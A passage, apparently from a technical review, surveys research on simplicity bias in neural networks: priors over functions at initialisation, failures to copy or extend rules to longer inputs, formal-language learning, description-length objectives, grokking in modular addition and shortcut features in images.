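The theory behind this pattern starts with the universal prior, under which any object with a 20-bit program has a probability of at least 2^(−20). *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) explains that, conversely, a high output probability suggests that a short program exists. Levin's coding theorem (1974) bounds the probability of an object x between 2^(−K(x)) and a constant times 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x.

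A neural network is not a universal machine, but half of the theorem carries over. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights give the function f. The matching prefix code gives f a word of −log₂ P(f) bits, rounded up. A program that contains the network's layout and the rule for drawing the weights can calculate all these probabilities, rebuild the code and translate the word back into f. (This assumes weights of finite precision.) The word and this program together describe f, so K(f) is at most −log₂ P(f) + c, where c is mainly the length of the program. Rearranging gives

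P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

Any function that random weights produce often must therefore have a short description. In practice, researchers replace K with an estimate such as the Lempel-Ziv measure and write the bound as 2^(−aK + b), where a and b depend on the network and the measure but not on f.

The constant c matters a lot here. A program can reproduce any seven-bit function by listing its 128 outputs, so none of these functions is much more complex than 128 bits. If describing the network takes more bits than that, the bound permits every possible distribution. The theorem therefore makes the steep fall in the experiment plausible but does not imply it.

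The bound is also only an upper limit, even when c is small. A prior that gives every function the same probability of 2^(−128) satisfies it without favouring any function. Nor does the bound guarantee that a particular simple function is common, since the network may have no easy way to carry out its short program. Mingard and colleagues give an example with five input bits. The function that answers 1 when the last two bits are equal, described by the string 1001 repeated eight times, never appeared in a hundred million draws. The function that copies the fourth bit is described by 0011 repeated eight times. The two strings have the same estimated complexity because each splits into four words, but trained networks learned the copying function much more easily.

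Such cases make up only a small part of the total probability. By Kraft's inequality, the values 2^(−K(f)) add up to at most 1, so a random draw has less than a 0.1% chance of producing one of the functions whose probability is more than 1,000 times smaller than 2^(−K(f)). But the network's bias doesn't help a user who needs one of these functions.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

To vary the simplicity bias, Mingard and colleagues used neurons with the tanh function, which maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. A deep tanh network's behaviour depends on σ_w, the spread of its random weights after adjusting for the width of the layers. When σ_w is small, the network is in an ordered regime, where different inputs become more alike from layer to layer, and when it is large, the network is in a chaotic regime, where similar inputs soon become unrelated. In networks without constant offsets,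 the boundary between the two regimes is at σ_w = 1.

Mingard and colleagues show that the bias disappears in the chaotic limit. As the width, depth and σ_w grow without bound, the outputs for any two different inputs become uncorrelated. The network's 128 outputs then behave like 128 coin tosses, so every function has the same probability.

The experiments mostly compare σ_w = 1 with σ_w = 8. Even at σ_w = 8, the network is strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This estimate relies on extrapolation, because even these functions have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−14), far too low to observe in a hundred million draws.

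A preference of this size is still too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. If each function's probability falls like 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to have low complexity as high complexity. If the probability falls only like 2^(−0.8K), ten extra bits of complexity give 1,024 times as many functions, each 256 times less probable, so their total probability is 4 times as high. With 100 extra bits, the total is about a million times as high. At σ_w = 1, the measured total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. At σ_w = 8, it was overwhelmingly on complex functions.

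### Test error after training

To see how this affects learning, Mingard and colleagues picked target functions of different complexities and trained each network on the answers to 64 of the 128 inputs. They stopped training when the network made no errors on those 64, then tested it on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit the training answers in each case, so a learner that picks one at random gets half of the test inputs wrong on average.

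On simple targets, networks that started at σ_w = 1 had much lower test errors than those at σ_w = 8. The difference shrank as the target became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. Over 1,000 random starts, the function that the σ_w = 1 network learned most often was usually simpler than the target, whereas the σ_w = 8 network usually learned functions that were too complex. Because the architecture, data and training algorithm were the same, the comparison supports the claim that the prior matters.

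Another experiment discarded every learned function above a chosen limit on complexity. Only 2^28 functions (about 268 million) fit the 100 training answers, so Mingard and colleagues could go through them all. The learner that picks at random had its lowest test error when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and its error grew steadily as the limit rose further. Raising the limit made little difference to the σ_w = 1 network, because its prior favours simple functions and it hardly ever learned the complex ones that a higher limit allowed.

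The bias can make functions such as parity harder to learn. With five input bits and 16 training answers, the σ_w = 1 network did worse than chance on the parity of all five bits. No-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner that beats chance on simple functions must do worse than chance on others. But with seven bits and 100 training answers, the same kind of network learned both parity and the repeated 1001 pattern well. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the large training set was part of the reason. Enough data can rule out the alternatives to a function even when its low prior probability makes it harder to learn.

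### Predicting the outcome from the prior and the data

Bayes' rule gives a prediction of what training will find. Before training, each function f has its prior probability P(f). The training data rule out every function that gets an answer wrong and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. If a function is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, it fits m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. Averaged over training sets, its probability after training should therefore be proportional to

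P(f) × (1 − ε)^m.

With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 5% of inputs matches them all about 3.7% of the time, and one that is wrong on 20% does so less than once in a million. A wrong function can end up more likely than the correct one only if its prior probability is high enough to make up for this.

Nobody can list the prior probabilities of all 2^128 functions, so Mingard and colleagues grouped the functions by complexity. For each complexity level, they multiplied the measured prior by the average survival probability of the five functions closest to the target. They then compared the result with the complexities of the functions that trained networks learned. The predictions followed the main trends for three target functions and several training set sizes. Using one function or fifty instead of five changed little.

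According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer asked for a statistical test of this agreement, and asked again when Mingard and colleagues didn't respond. The results showed that the prediction is a good but inexact approximation of the trained networks. The researchers measured the distance between distributions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It averaged about 0.27 between prediction and experiment, compared with 2.26 between the networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8. However, t-tests showed that the predicted and observed averages almost certainly differed in all but two cases.

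It also requires the target function, because ε is the error relative to the target. It can therefore explain how the prior and the data combine in a test case, but an engineer can't use it to predict what a network will learn from data whose rule is unknown.

The prior also gives a version of the Occam bound that uses P(S), the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set S, instead of a description of any single rule. For 64 examples and a 1% chance that the bound fails, the formula that Mingard and colleagues use limits the expected error to about 26% if P(S) is one in ten thousand. With a uniform prior, P(S) is 2^(−64) and the limit is 57%, which is higher than the error expected from guessing.

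### How architecture changes the prior

Even a single neuron has a simplicity bias. Consider one that adds up seven weighted input bits and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for every input exactly when no weight is positive. With random weights, this happens with probability 2^(−7), or 1 in 128, whereas a uniform choice among all functions of seven bits would give this function with probability 1 in 3.4 × 10^38. Mingard and colleagues summarise earlier work in which some of them proved that such a neuron is equally likely to output 1 for any possible number of inputs. Very few functions output 1 for almost no inputs, so each of them gets a large share of the probability. The neuron cannot compute parity with any weights.

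For very wide ReLU networks, the same earlier work proved that this bias towards unbalanced answers grows stronger with each added layer. The ReLU prior also barely changes with σ_w and stays close to that of a tanh network at σ_w = 1. In chaotic tanh networks, by contrast, adding layers weakens the bias. A very small σ_w makes a tanh network almost linear, which weakens the bias slightly but had no appreciable effect on test error. So the simplicity bias depends on the type of neuron, the depth and the scale of the weights, and not every network with many weights has it. Musat's partial results on random weights in looped transformers are another reason not to generalise from one design.

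Fink studies the effect of depth in a simpler machine that has no weights. Each layer contains k nodes, and each node computes a randomly chosen yes-or-no function of all k nodes below it. A final node of the same kind gives the output. Let ℓ = 2^k be the number of possible inputs, and suppose the output is currently 1 for i of them. Inserting a random layer underneath sends every input to a random pattern, so each input now gives 1 with probability i/ℓ. The new number of ones is j with probability

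C(ℓ, j) · (i/ℓ)^j · (1 − i/ℓ)^(ℓ − j),

where C(ℓ, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of ℓ. The count drifts at random from layer to layer until it reaches 0 or ℓ, where it stays, because a constant function remains constant however many layers feed into it. For k = 2, Fink's exact results are as follows.

| Layers below the output | Always 0 (or always 1) | Each function with one or three ones | Each function with two ones |
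|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 16.6% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 24.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

With more inputs, the drift has two stages. Among the non-constant functions, the number of ones first spreads out until every value is about equally likely. For k = 7, there are 128 functions with a single one and about 2.4 × 10^37 with 64 ones, so if the two groups have the same total probability, each function in the smaller group is about 2 × 10^35 times as probable as each in the larger. The probability of the constant functions grows more slowly. For k = 6, each of them has a probability of 0.1% after 9 layers, 5.6% after 27 and 48.4% after 243.

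In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026), Fink describes a proof that depth drives the outputs towards algorithmic probability before they collapse into the constants "true" and "false". A follow-up, *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (2026), derives the full distribution and finds a critical depth at which the bias is greatest. Beyond that depth, the machine becomes useless because it gives the same answer to every input.

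Simplicity has a narrow meaning in this proof, because the probability of a function in Fink's machine depends only on how many ones it has. The function that copies the first of seven bits has 64 ones, and so does a patternless function with 64 ones in random places, so they are equally probable although only the first has a short program. In real networks, however, Mingard and colleagues report that 010101... is much more common than the average function with equally many ones and zeros. Fink's proof therefore explains a preference for functions with mostly ones or mostly zeros, but not the preference for regular patterns.

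The machine has only 2^k possible patterns per layer, so two inputs often produce the same pattern, and no later layer can separate them. The neurons of a chaotic tanh network hold real numbers, so two inputs can keep moving apart. This is probably why depth simplifies the machine's functions but makes the tanh network's functions more complex.

### Does gradient descent sample from the prior?

The prior describes networks before training. In principle, one could train a network without gradients by drawing random weights until they fit all the examples. This method would find each fitting function with exactly the probability that Bayes' rule gives it. If random weights compute the target with probability one in a million, a million draws are enough on average. If the probability is 10^(−30), the method is impractical, which is why practitioners use gradients. The prior explains trained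 networks only if gradient descent finds the same functions with probabilities similar to those under random sampling.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis tested this in 2021 by comparing how often stochastic gradient descent found particular functions with the probabilities from the Bayesian calculation. They reported approximate agreement for several types of network, on images of digits and clothing and on film reviews. The calculation treated the networks as infinitely wide, which turns them into Gaussian processes, statistical models whose predictions follow from a formula. The 2025 study repeated the comparison on seven-bit functions, using a layer of 16,384 neurons to approximate infinite width, and again found close agreement.

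These tests suggest that gradient descent needs no special bias of its own to generalise reasonably well, but they don't show that it has none. The best evidence against a purely prior-based account is in the supplement to the 2025 paper. Changing σ_w barely affects the prior of a ReLU network. When Mingard and colleagues trained ReLU networks with cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, the networks generalised well at every σ_w. This supports the main argument, because it suggests that large starting weights are harmless if they don't change the prior. But when they trained the same networks with squared error, large starting weights made generalisation much worse, although the prior over functions was the same. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to solutions whose outputs lie too close to the border between the two answers.

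Keskar and colleagues found that training with small batches can improve generalisation by up to 5% compared with large ones, a difference that a prior fixed before training cannot produce. Networks of ordinary width also learn features, meaning that their inner layers change to suit the data, whereas in the standard infinite-width limit these layers stay as they were at the start. Mingard and colleagues think feature learning probably explains much of the advantage of deep networks on large datasets. They call it a second-order effect, meaning that it improves a network that already generalises.

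One reviewer doubted that the first-order question was still open, since the theory of infinitely wide networks can already calculate their test error. That theory breaks a target function into components and predicts a low error if a few of the network's favoured components are enough to build it. The authors replied that such calculations show whether a network suits a task, but not why it so often does. Their own explanation is that the prior falls as fast as the number of functions grows. The reviewer accepted the revised paper, though this explanation still depends on real data being simple, which the experiments with chosen targets assume.

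### From seven bits to large models

Another reviewer never accepted the approach, objecting in the *Peer Review File* that nobody uses a ten-layer network of width 40 on seven binary variables and that the paper's title should have said it was about such networks. The authors compared their system to the Ising model, a simple grid of tiny magnets that physicists use to study magnetism in far more complicated real materials. They argued that the small system fully captures the central puzzle, because the network can fit the training answers in about 10^19 ways and still arrives at a good one. This is a fair reply to the claim that the system is too small to show overfitting, but it doesn't establish that the same prior explains a network with a different design and a different kind of data.

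In response to the reviews, Mingard and colleagues added an experiment with 128 input bits, training networks on up to 16,384 of the 2^128 possible inputs. Networks with σ_w = 1 and 2 learned to copy the first bit, and with enough data those with larger σ_w began to learn it too. No network learned the parity of all 128 bits or a random function. The pattern matches the smaller experiments, but at this size the researchers could no longer measure each function's prior probability.

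The image experiments have the same limitation. Mingard and colleagues trained networks of width 200 on 1,000 MNIST handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Test error rose with σ_w and, in the chaotic regime, with depth. For the digits, they estimated complexity by counting the images that lie close to an input with a different label. By this measure, too, larger starting weights produced more complex random functions. When they replaced 25% or 50% of the training labels with random ones, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank, as it had on complex seven-bit targets. These similarities make the explanation plausible for plain networks on images, but Mingard and colleagues used a different measure of complexity here and did not calculate the outcome directly.

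Large language models differ even more from the networks sampled in these experiments. They use transformers, train on long sequences and learn features extensively, and a hundred million random draws would reveal almost nothing about their priors beyond the most common functions. Mingard and colleagues write that recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes largely from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias already present at the start of training.

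## Training on patterns whose shortest rule is known

Sampling experiments work only for very small networks and depend on estimates of complexity. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing a rule with a known short program, training a network on some of the rule's inputs, and testing it on inputs of a different kind. Even an approximation that fits the training data perfectly will usually fail on these new inputs, where the exact rule still works.

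### Copying a binary number

Joar Skalse, who worked on the 2021 comparison of gradient descent with random sampling, gave an example in an online discussion. A fully connected network, in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next, receives a number as a string of bits and has to output the same string. "Output equals input" is a very short program. Skalse said, without giving measurements, that a network trained only on odd numbers will not reliably copy even ones, or vice versa, and that one trained on a certain range will fail outside it. He explained that the rule "the nth output equals the nth input" has no simple representation in such a network, so few of the possible weight settings produce it.

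The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the reverse case in 1998, with even numbers for training and odd ones for testing. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, measured it on the numbers from 0 to 31, written in five bits. A single-layer linear network had a mean squared error of 0.000008 on the even numbers and 0.99 on the odd ones. Copying the first four bits correctly and always writing 0 for the last would give an error of 1 on the odd numbers.

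The last digit of an even binary number is always 0. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input that passes through it, so training on even numbers never changes the weights that lead out of the last input. Each output also has its own weights, so learning to copy the first four digits does not help the network copy the fifth. A convolutional network, which applies the same few weights at every position, had an error of only 0.00003 on the odd numbers. Mitchell and colleagues also got the original network to copy correctly by representing the digit 1 as the number 0 and vice versa, but they call this a cheap hack because it would fail if more than one digit were constant.

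*Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) supports Skalse's claim about ranges, using a single numerical input instead of bits. Networks were trained to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5, then tested on numbers between −20 and 20. Their errors rose steeply outside the training range, but less so when the neurons' response was closer to a straight line.

*The Next Decade in AI* (2020) restates Marcus's finding that neither adding hidden layers nor enlarging them solved the copying problem. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) proves a related result for feed-forward networks of any depth. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) illustrates the problem with two-letter words, where AA, GG, LL and MM are good and AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Most people immediately conclude that YY is good and YZ is bad.

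Suppose the network has a separate input for each letter in each position. Exchanging the inputs for Y and Z in the second position turns YY into YZ but leaves every training word unchanged, because neither letter occurs in training. The random starting weights for the two inputs come from the same distribution, so on average the trained network will score YY no higher than YZ. This proof would not apply if the code for Y shared some inputs with the codes for A and G, because the exchange would then alter the training data.

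According to *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021), these networks' lack of bias towards copying is unsurprising, because in many of their uses there is nothing to copy. A photo classifier, for example, has thousands of inputs and perhaps ten outputs. The architecture can supply this bias. In *Identity Crisis* (2019), when networks were trained to copy from a single example, some architectures tended strongly to memorise the example and others to generalise.

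### The rule of lowest degree

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues identify the rule that some networks learn instead of the intended one in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023). If bits take the values 1 and −1, every function of them is a weighted sum of products of bits. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it. When some combinations of bits never occur in training, many sums fit the data. Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient descent on three simplified kinds of network finds the sum with the least weight on products of high degree. In their experiments, transformers that read the whole input at once tended to do the same.

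This explains the copying failure. The correct rule for the last digit copies a single input bit, which has degree 1. Always writing 0 also fits the training data and has degree 0, so the network learns that instead. The network is still biased toward simplicity as measured by degree, but not as measured by program length, since copying all five digits takes a shorter program than copying four and writing 0 for the last.

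The same bias can produce less obvious errors. The majority of three votes is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2.

If the first two voters never both vote no (−1) in training, the function

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

fits every example and has degree 2 instead of 3. When the first two voters do vote no and the third votes yes, it gives +1, so the minority wins. Abbe and colleagues note that very large learning rates and some other architectures weaken the preference for low degree.

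The bias also affects how networks generalize to longer inputs. Suppose a network has 20 inputs, but in training only the first 10 vary and the rest are always 1. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the lowest-degree function that fits such data ignores the constant inputs. A network with this bias could therefore learn at most the parity of the first 10 bits, even if the true rule is the parity of all 20.

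### Regular, context-free and context-sensitive patterns

Formal languages provide a more systematic set of rules with known short programs. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks these languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of internal states, and two are enough for parity. Some context-free languages, such as the set of palindromes, also need a stack, where the machine can read only the top symbol. Some context-sensitive languages, such as the set of all words written twice (011011, for example), need a tape that the machine can read and rewrite at any cell, but whose length depends on the input.

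In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks from these levels. They trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They compared transformers with recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal state. Some recurrent networks also had a stack or a tape, and LSTMs had memory cells that can act as counters. The table shows the average test accuracy, in percent, of the best network of each type.

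| Task | Level | Recurrent | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reversing a string | Context-free | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Writing a string twice | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| Binary multiplication | Context-sensitive | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |
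| Sorting | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

Delétang and colleagues counted a task as solved if accuracy was at least 90%. Guessing gives 20% on sorting and 50% on the other tasks shown. Plain recurrent networks solved only the four regular tasks, those with a stack solved seven tasks, and those with a tape solved eleven. So gradient descent often found a rule that worked at more than ten times the training length when the network had the right kind of memory, but more training data did not make up for the wrong kind.

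A network can learn an exact rule without learning the simplest state machine for it. Parity needs only two states, but the internal states of a recurrent network trained on it formed four clusters, one for each combination of the result so far and the last symbol.

Transformers solved only two of the fifteen tasks, sorting and checking whether the first and last symbols match. Delétang and colleagues suspected that they failed the others because the numbers marking each symbol's position take unfamiliar values in longer strings. In a transformer trained to reverse strings, the first layer's activity was similar for lengths 40 and 50 but completely different for length 150. These transformers learned from scratch and gave their answers without writing intermediate steps. The researchers caution that their failure to find suitable weights doesn't prove that none exist.

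### Which rules transformers extend to longer inputs

Later work found a better measure than the Chomsky hierarchy for transformers, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) summarises its development. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer behaves correctly on inputs longer than any in training (length generalisation) if and only if the rule has a short program in RASP-L, a programming language that imitates a transformer's operations. Huang and colleagues then proved a version of this for an idealised training procedure and a related language, C-RASP.

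A C-RASP program counts the earlier positions that meet some condition and compares the counts. For example, it can check that brackets are balanced and never nested more than four deep by checking that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones is between 0 and 4 at every position and 0 at the end. A transformer can apply the same comparison at any length. But transformers have trouble with some regular languages that depend on a repeating cycle, even though a machine with a few states can recognise them.

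Results on addition depend heavily on the training setup. In experiments from 2021 that Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite, models with 50 million to 3 billion weights trained on 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, but models trained on 30 digits generalised to 60. Beyond a certain amount, more data made little difference. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) reports that researchers have also turned failures into successes on some tasks by changing the format of the problem, marking positions differently or letting the model write intermediate steps.

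### How long the training strings must be

Chen, Ma and Li ask what would happen if training worked perfectly. Their ideal learner sees every string up to some length N, each with the correct yes-or-no label, and picks the least complex rule that fits. Gold's work on enumeration guarantees that such a learner succeeds on each language class they study once N is large enough, but it doesn't show how large N must be.

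They prove that, in the worst case, no learner can identify the true rule from shorter strings. Consider all rules of complexity up to c, and let N be the smallest length such that every two of them disagree on some string of length N or less. With only shorter strings, two of the rules fit the same data, and a learner that picks one is wrong if the other is true. With all strings up to length N, the true rule is the only one of complexity up to c that fits, so the least complex fitting rule is the true one.

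When the complexity of a regular language is measured by its number of states, c, the ideal learner can identify the language from training strings of length 2c − 2 or less. Parity needs two states, so the seven strings of length 2 or less, including the empty string, are enough. The transformers in the 2022 experiments trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and still scored close to chance on parity. But finding the smallest machine is NP-hard in general, so the ideal learner may need an impractical amount of computation.

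There is no computable bound on the string length needed to identify a context-free grammar, which is a list of replacement rules. For example, the two rules "S becomes aSb" and "S becomes nothing" generate every string of n a's followed by n b's. If a program could calculate a sufficient length from the complexity c, another program could decide whether two grammars generate the same language by comparing them on all strings up to that length. No program can decide this, even for grammars whose rules each contain at most one replaceable symbol on the right. A sufficient length exists for every c, because only finitely many grammars have complexity up to c, but it grows faster than any computable function. This result describes the worst case, and many grammars are easy to identify from short strings.

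Chen and colleagues found computable bounds on the training length needed for C-RASP programs with one layer of counting and for some with two. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues then proved that no computable bound covers all two-layer programs. For any equation in whole numbers, they construct a program that accepts only strings whose letter counts solve the equation, and at least one string for each solution. If the smallest solution is very large, the program rejects every short string, so a learner that sees only short strings cannot distinguish it from a program that rejects everything. No algorithm can decide in general whether such an equation has a solution, so none can calculate a length that is always sufficient.

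The result also holds for transformers whose attention becomes more precise as the input grows. For transformers with fixed precision, as on real hardware, there is a computable bound on the length of training strings needed, but it is exponential in the size of the program, and some programs need strings that long. If the bound were exactly 2^s for a program of size s, a program of size 50 could require training strings of about 10^15 symbols. So even a perfect preference for simple rules does not guarantee length generalisation from practical training data.

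### Counting a's and b's

A person can guess the rule "n a's followed by n b's" from short training strings, but standard training does not find it exactly. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) trained LSTMs with three memory cells to predict the next symbol in such strings. Once the first b appears, the rest of the string is determined, and the network must know how many a's came before to predict it. The study covered 3,360 combinations of training set size, starting weights, regularisation and other settings.

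The network with the best validation loss had trained on strings with n up to 21. It was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. The counter in its memory was slightly inaccurate. In tests with n up to 1,500, its accuracy on the predictable symbols was 77.3%.

Lan and colleagues also built an LSTM by hand that is correct for every n. One memory cell adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. The network's gates, which control what enters and stays in memory, must be almost fully open to keep the count exact. This requires large weights, so the researchers used 127 and its multiples. They compared the two networks on several training objectives, where lower scores are better.

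| Objective | Exact network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With penalty on absolute weights | 250 | 16.7 |
| With penalty on squared weights | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| With description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The two weight penalties here have a coefficient of 0.1. The networks have nearly the same prediction loss, so the penalty determines which has the lower total loss. A single weight of 127 adds 16,129 to the sum of squares, and both weight penalties therefore favour the inexact network. Description length instead counts the bits needed to write each weight as a fraction, so 127 adds few bits, while a small weight such as 1,117/50,000 adds many. Musat's theorem linking small weights to short programs doesn't apply here, because it requires a looped transformer whose weights can take only a few values.

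Part of the difference in description length probably comes from gradient descent, which produces weights with many decimal places. Lan and colleagues rounded these weights to fractions with denominators of up to 1,000, and such fractions usually have long codes whatever rule the network computes. The researchers also plotted each objective at settings near the exact network. Among those settings, only the description-length objective had its minimum at the exact network. They could not search the whole space and acknowledge that better or worse solutions may lie elsewhere.

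### Training on description length

Gradient descent cannot minimise description length directly, because a tiny change in a weight can greatly change the length of the fraction that encodes it. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) instead used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with the best scores. On the language of n a's followed by n b's, this method reached the best possible loss on training and test data. Minimising the network's size alone produced an empty network. Replacing description length with a penalty on squared weights produced an infinite test loss, because the network gave zero probability to a symbol that occurred. Lan and colleagues report that the method also found networks that are correct for strings of any length in two other counting languages.

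Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to six languages. They started with a network that already solved each task, so the experiment tested whether optimizing an objective would preserve a good solution. The genetic algorithm could change the network's weights and structure. The table shows the percentage gap between the final network's test loss and the theoretical optimum.

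| Language | Description length | Absolute weights | Squared weights | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n a's, then n b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| n a's, n b's, then n c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Simple English sentences | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

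Networks without a penalty still had a size limit of three times the description length of the starting network. Much of the damage under the other objectives came from networks that grew to fit chance patterns in the training data. When Abudy and colleagues allowed changes only to the weights, every objective stayed within 1.3% of the optimum on the first three languages. When they started gradient descent at the exact solution for these languages, it moved away, both with either weight penalty and with no penalty.

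Minimizing description length did not always preserve the exact rule either. For two kinds of bracket, the exact starting network took 579 bits and encoded the training data in about 2,122 bits. The search replaced it with a network of 327 bits that encoded the data in about 2,130. The new network was 252 bits shorter and needed about 9 more bits to encode the data, so it scored better on the objective, although it predicted the test strings less well. If those 9 extra bits grew in proportion to the sample, the exact network would score better only with about 29 times as much data. The search may have missed a shorter exact network. If it did not, the shortest total description of this training set uses a network that only approximates the rule.

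### From memorising to adding

Standard training does find the general rule in modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number p. For p = 97, there are 9,409 pairs. A network may soon correctly answer all the pairs it was trained on while failing on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rises abruptly. Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking. Weight decay was essential in their experiments, according to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026).

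The trained networks add by rotation, as researchers discovered by examining the weights. A network places each number a on a circle at an angle of 2πka/p, where k is a whole number that sets the frequency. Adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for their sum, and a full turn takes care of the remainder, as on a clock face. The network can then score each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

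For p = 97, this equals 1 only for the correct answer. With k = 1, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, but combining several frequencies gives the correct answer a clearer lead.

*To grok or not to grok* (2023) found that in two-layer networks for p = 97, each neuron's weights varied periodically with the input number after the jump in accuracy. The paper also gives a formula for periodic weights that make a sufficiently wide network correct on every pair, so gradient descent had produced weights of the same form as a known exact solution.

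*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) divides training into three stages. The network first memorises the training pairs. Weight decay then removes leftover noise from the weights, and finally refines them until only a few frequencies remain.

The general rule may begin to form well before the accuracy rises. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), researchers measured the timing of the periodic patterns in trained networks and built idealised networks with the same timing. When the trained networks had 0.40% accuracy, the idealised versions had 95.8%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. Some of the idealised networks' accuracy comes from the researchers' knowledge of the solution, because the periodic form was built in, but the correct timing came from the trained networks. As in Barak and colleagues' parity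 experiments, the networks made progress towards the rule while their accuracy stayed flat.

### What weight decay contributes

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 training runs on addition with p = 23, covering 84 learning rates and 90 strengths of weight decay. Each run trained on 368 of the 529 pairs. The paper sorts the runs into four outcomes and gives an example of each.

| Outcome | Learning rate | Weight decay |
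|---|---|---|
| Memorises the training pairs only | 0.87 | 0.000033 |
| Generalises to the other pairs | 2.36 | 0.00012 |
| Fits the training pairs, then forgets them | 1.43 | 0.0012 |
| Never fits the training pairs | 28.7 | 0.00019 |

The network that generalised first reached 90% accuracy on the unseen pairs after 8,300 updates. The examples differ in learning rate as well as weight decay, so they don't isolate the effect of either. But they fit the claim in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that periodic weights form only when weight decay exceeds a threshold. The forgetting run suggests there is also an upper limit, beyond which the penalty removes weights the network needs.

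Description length is a plausible explanation. Storing 368 answers takes about 1,665 bits, since each is one of 23 numbers, whereas the program for modular addition fits on one line. If the periodic solution also needs smaller weights than the memorised table, weight decay will gradually favour it. In the experiments with a's and b's, the exact rule needed large weights, so the same kind of penalty favoured an approximation. Weight decay therefore helps a network learn a short rule only if its architecture can compute the rule with small weights.

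Modular addition is also an easier test of generalisation than copying unseen digits or counting in longer strings. The numbers in the unseen pairs also appear in training pairs, so the network can learn where each number belongs on the circle. A network trained on addition with p = 97 has no input for the number 98, although the program for modular addition works for numbers of any size.

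## Training on data that two rules fit

In Mitchell and colleagues' copying experiment, two rules fit the even numbers used to train the network, and testing it on odd numbers showed which rule it had learned. Other researchers deliberately build training data that an easy rule and a different rule both fit, exactly or almost exactly, then test the network on new data where the two rules disagree. This method doesn't require knowing the shortest program for either rule, so it also works for photographs, language models and agents that play games.

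### An easy feature beside a hard one

In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues made a classification task from images that each joined two small pictures, a handwritten 0 or 1 and a photograph of a car or a truck. Each digit always came with the same kind of vehicle, so either picture was enough to identify the class. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the task in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* and trained a small image transformer on it.

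The network classified 99.85% of ordinary test images correctly. Replacing the vehicles with randomly chosen ones left its accuracy at 99.85%, but doing the same to the digits lowered it to 48.05%, about chance. The network had relied almost entirely on the digits, probably because once it had learned to use them, almost no error remained for gradient descent to reduce by learning about the vehicles.

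### When a longer rule is worth its cost

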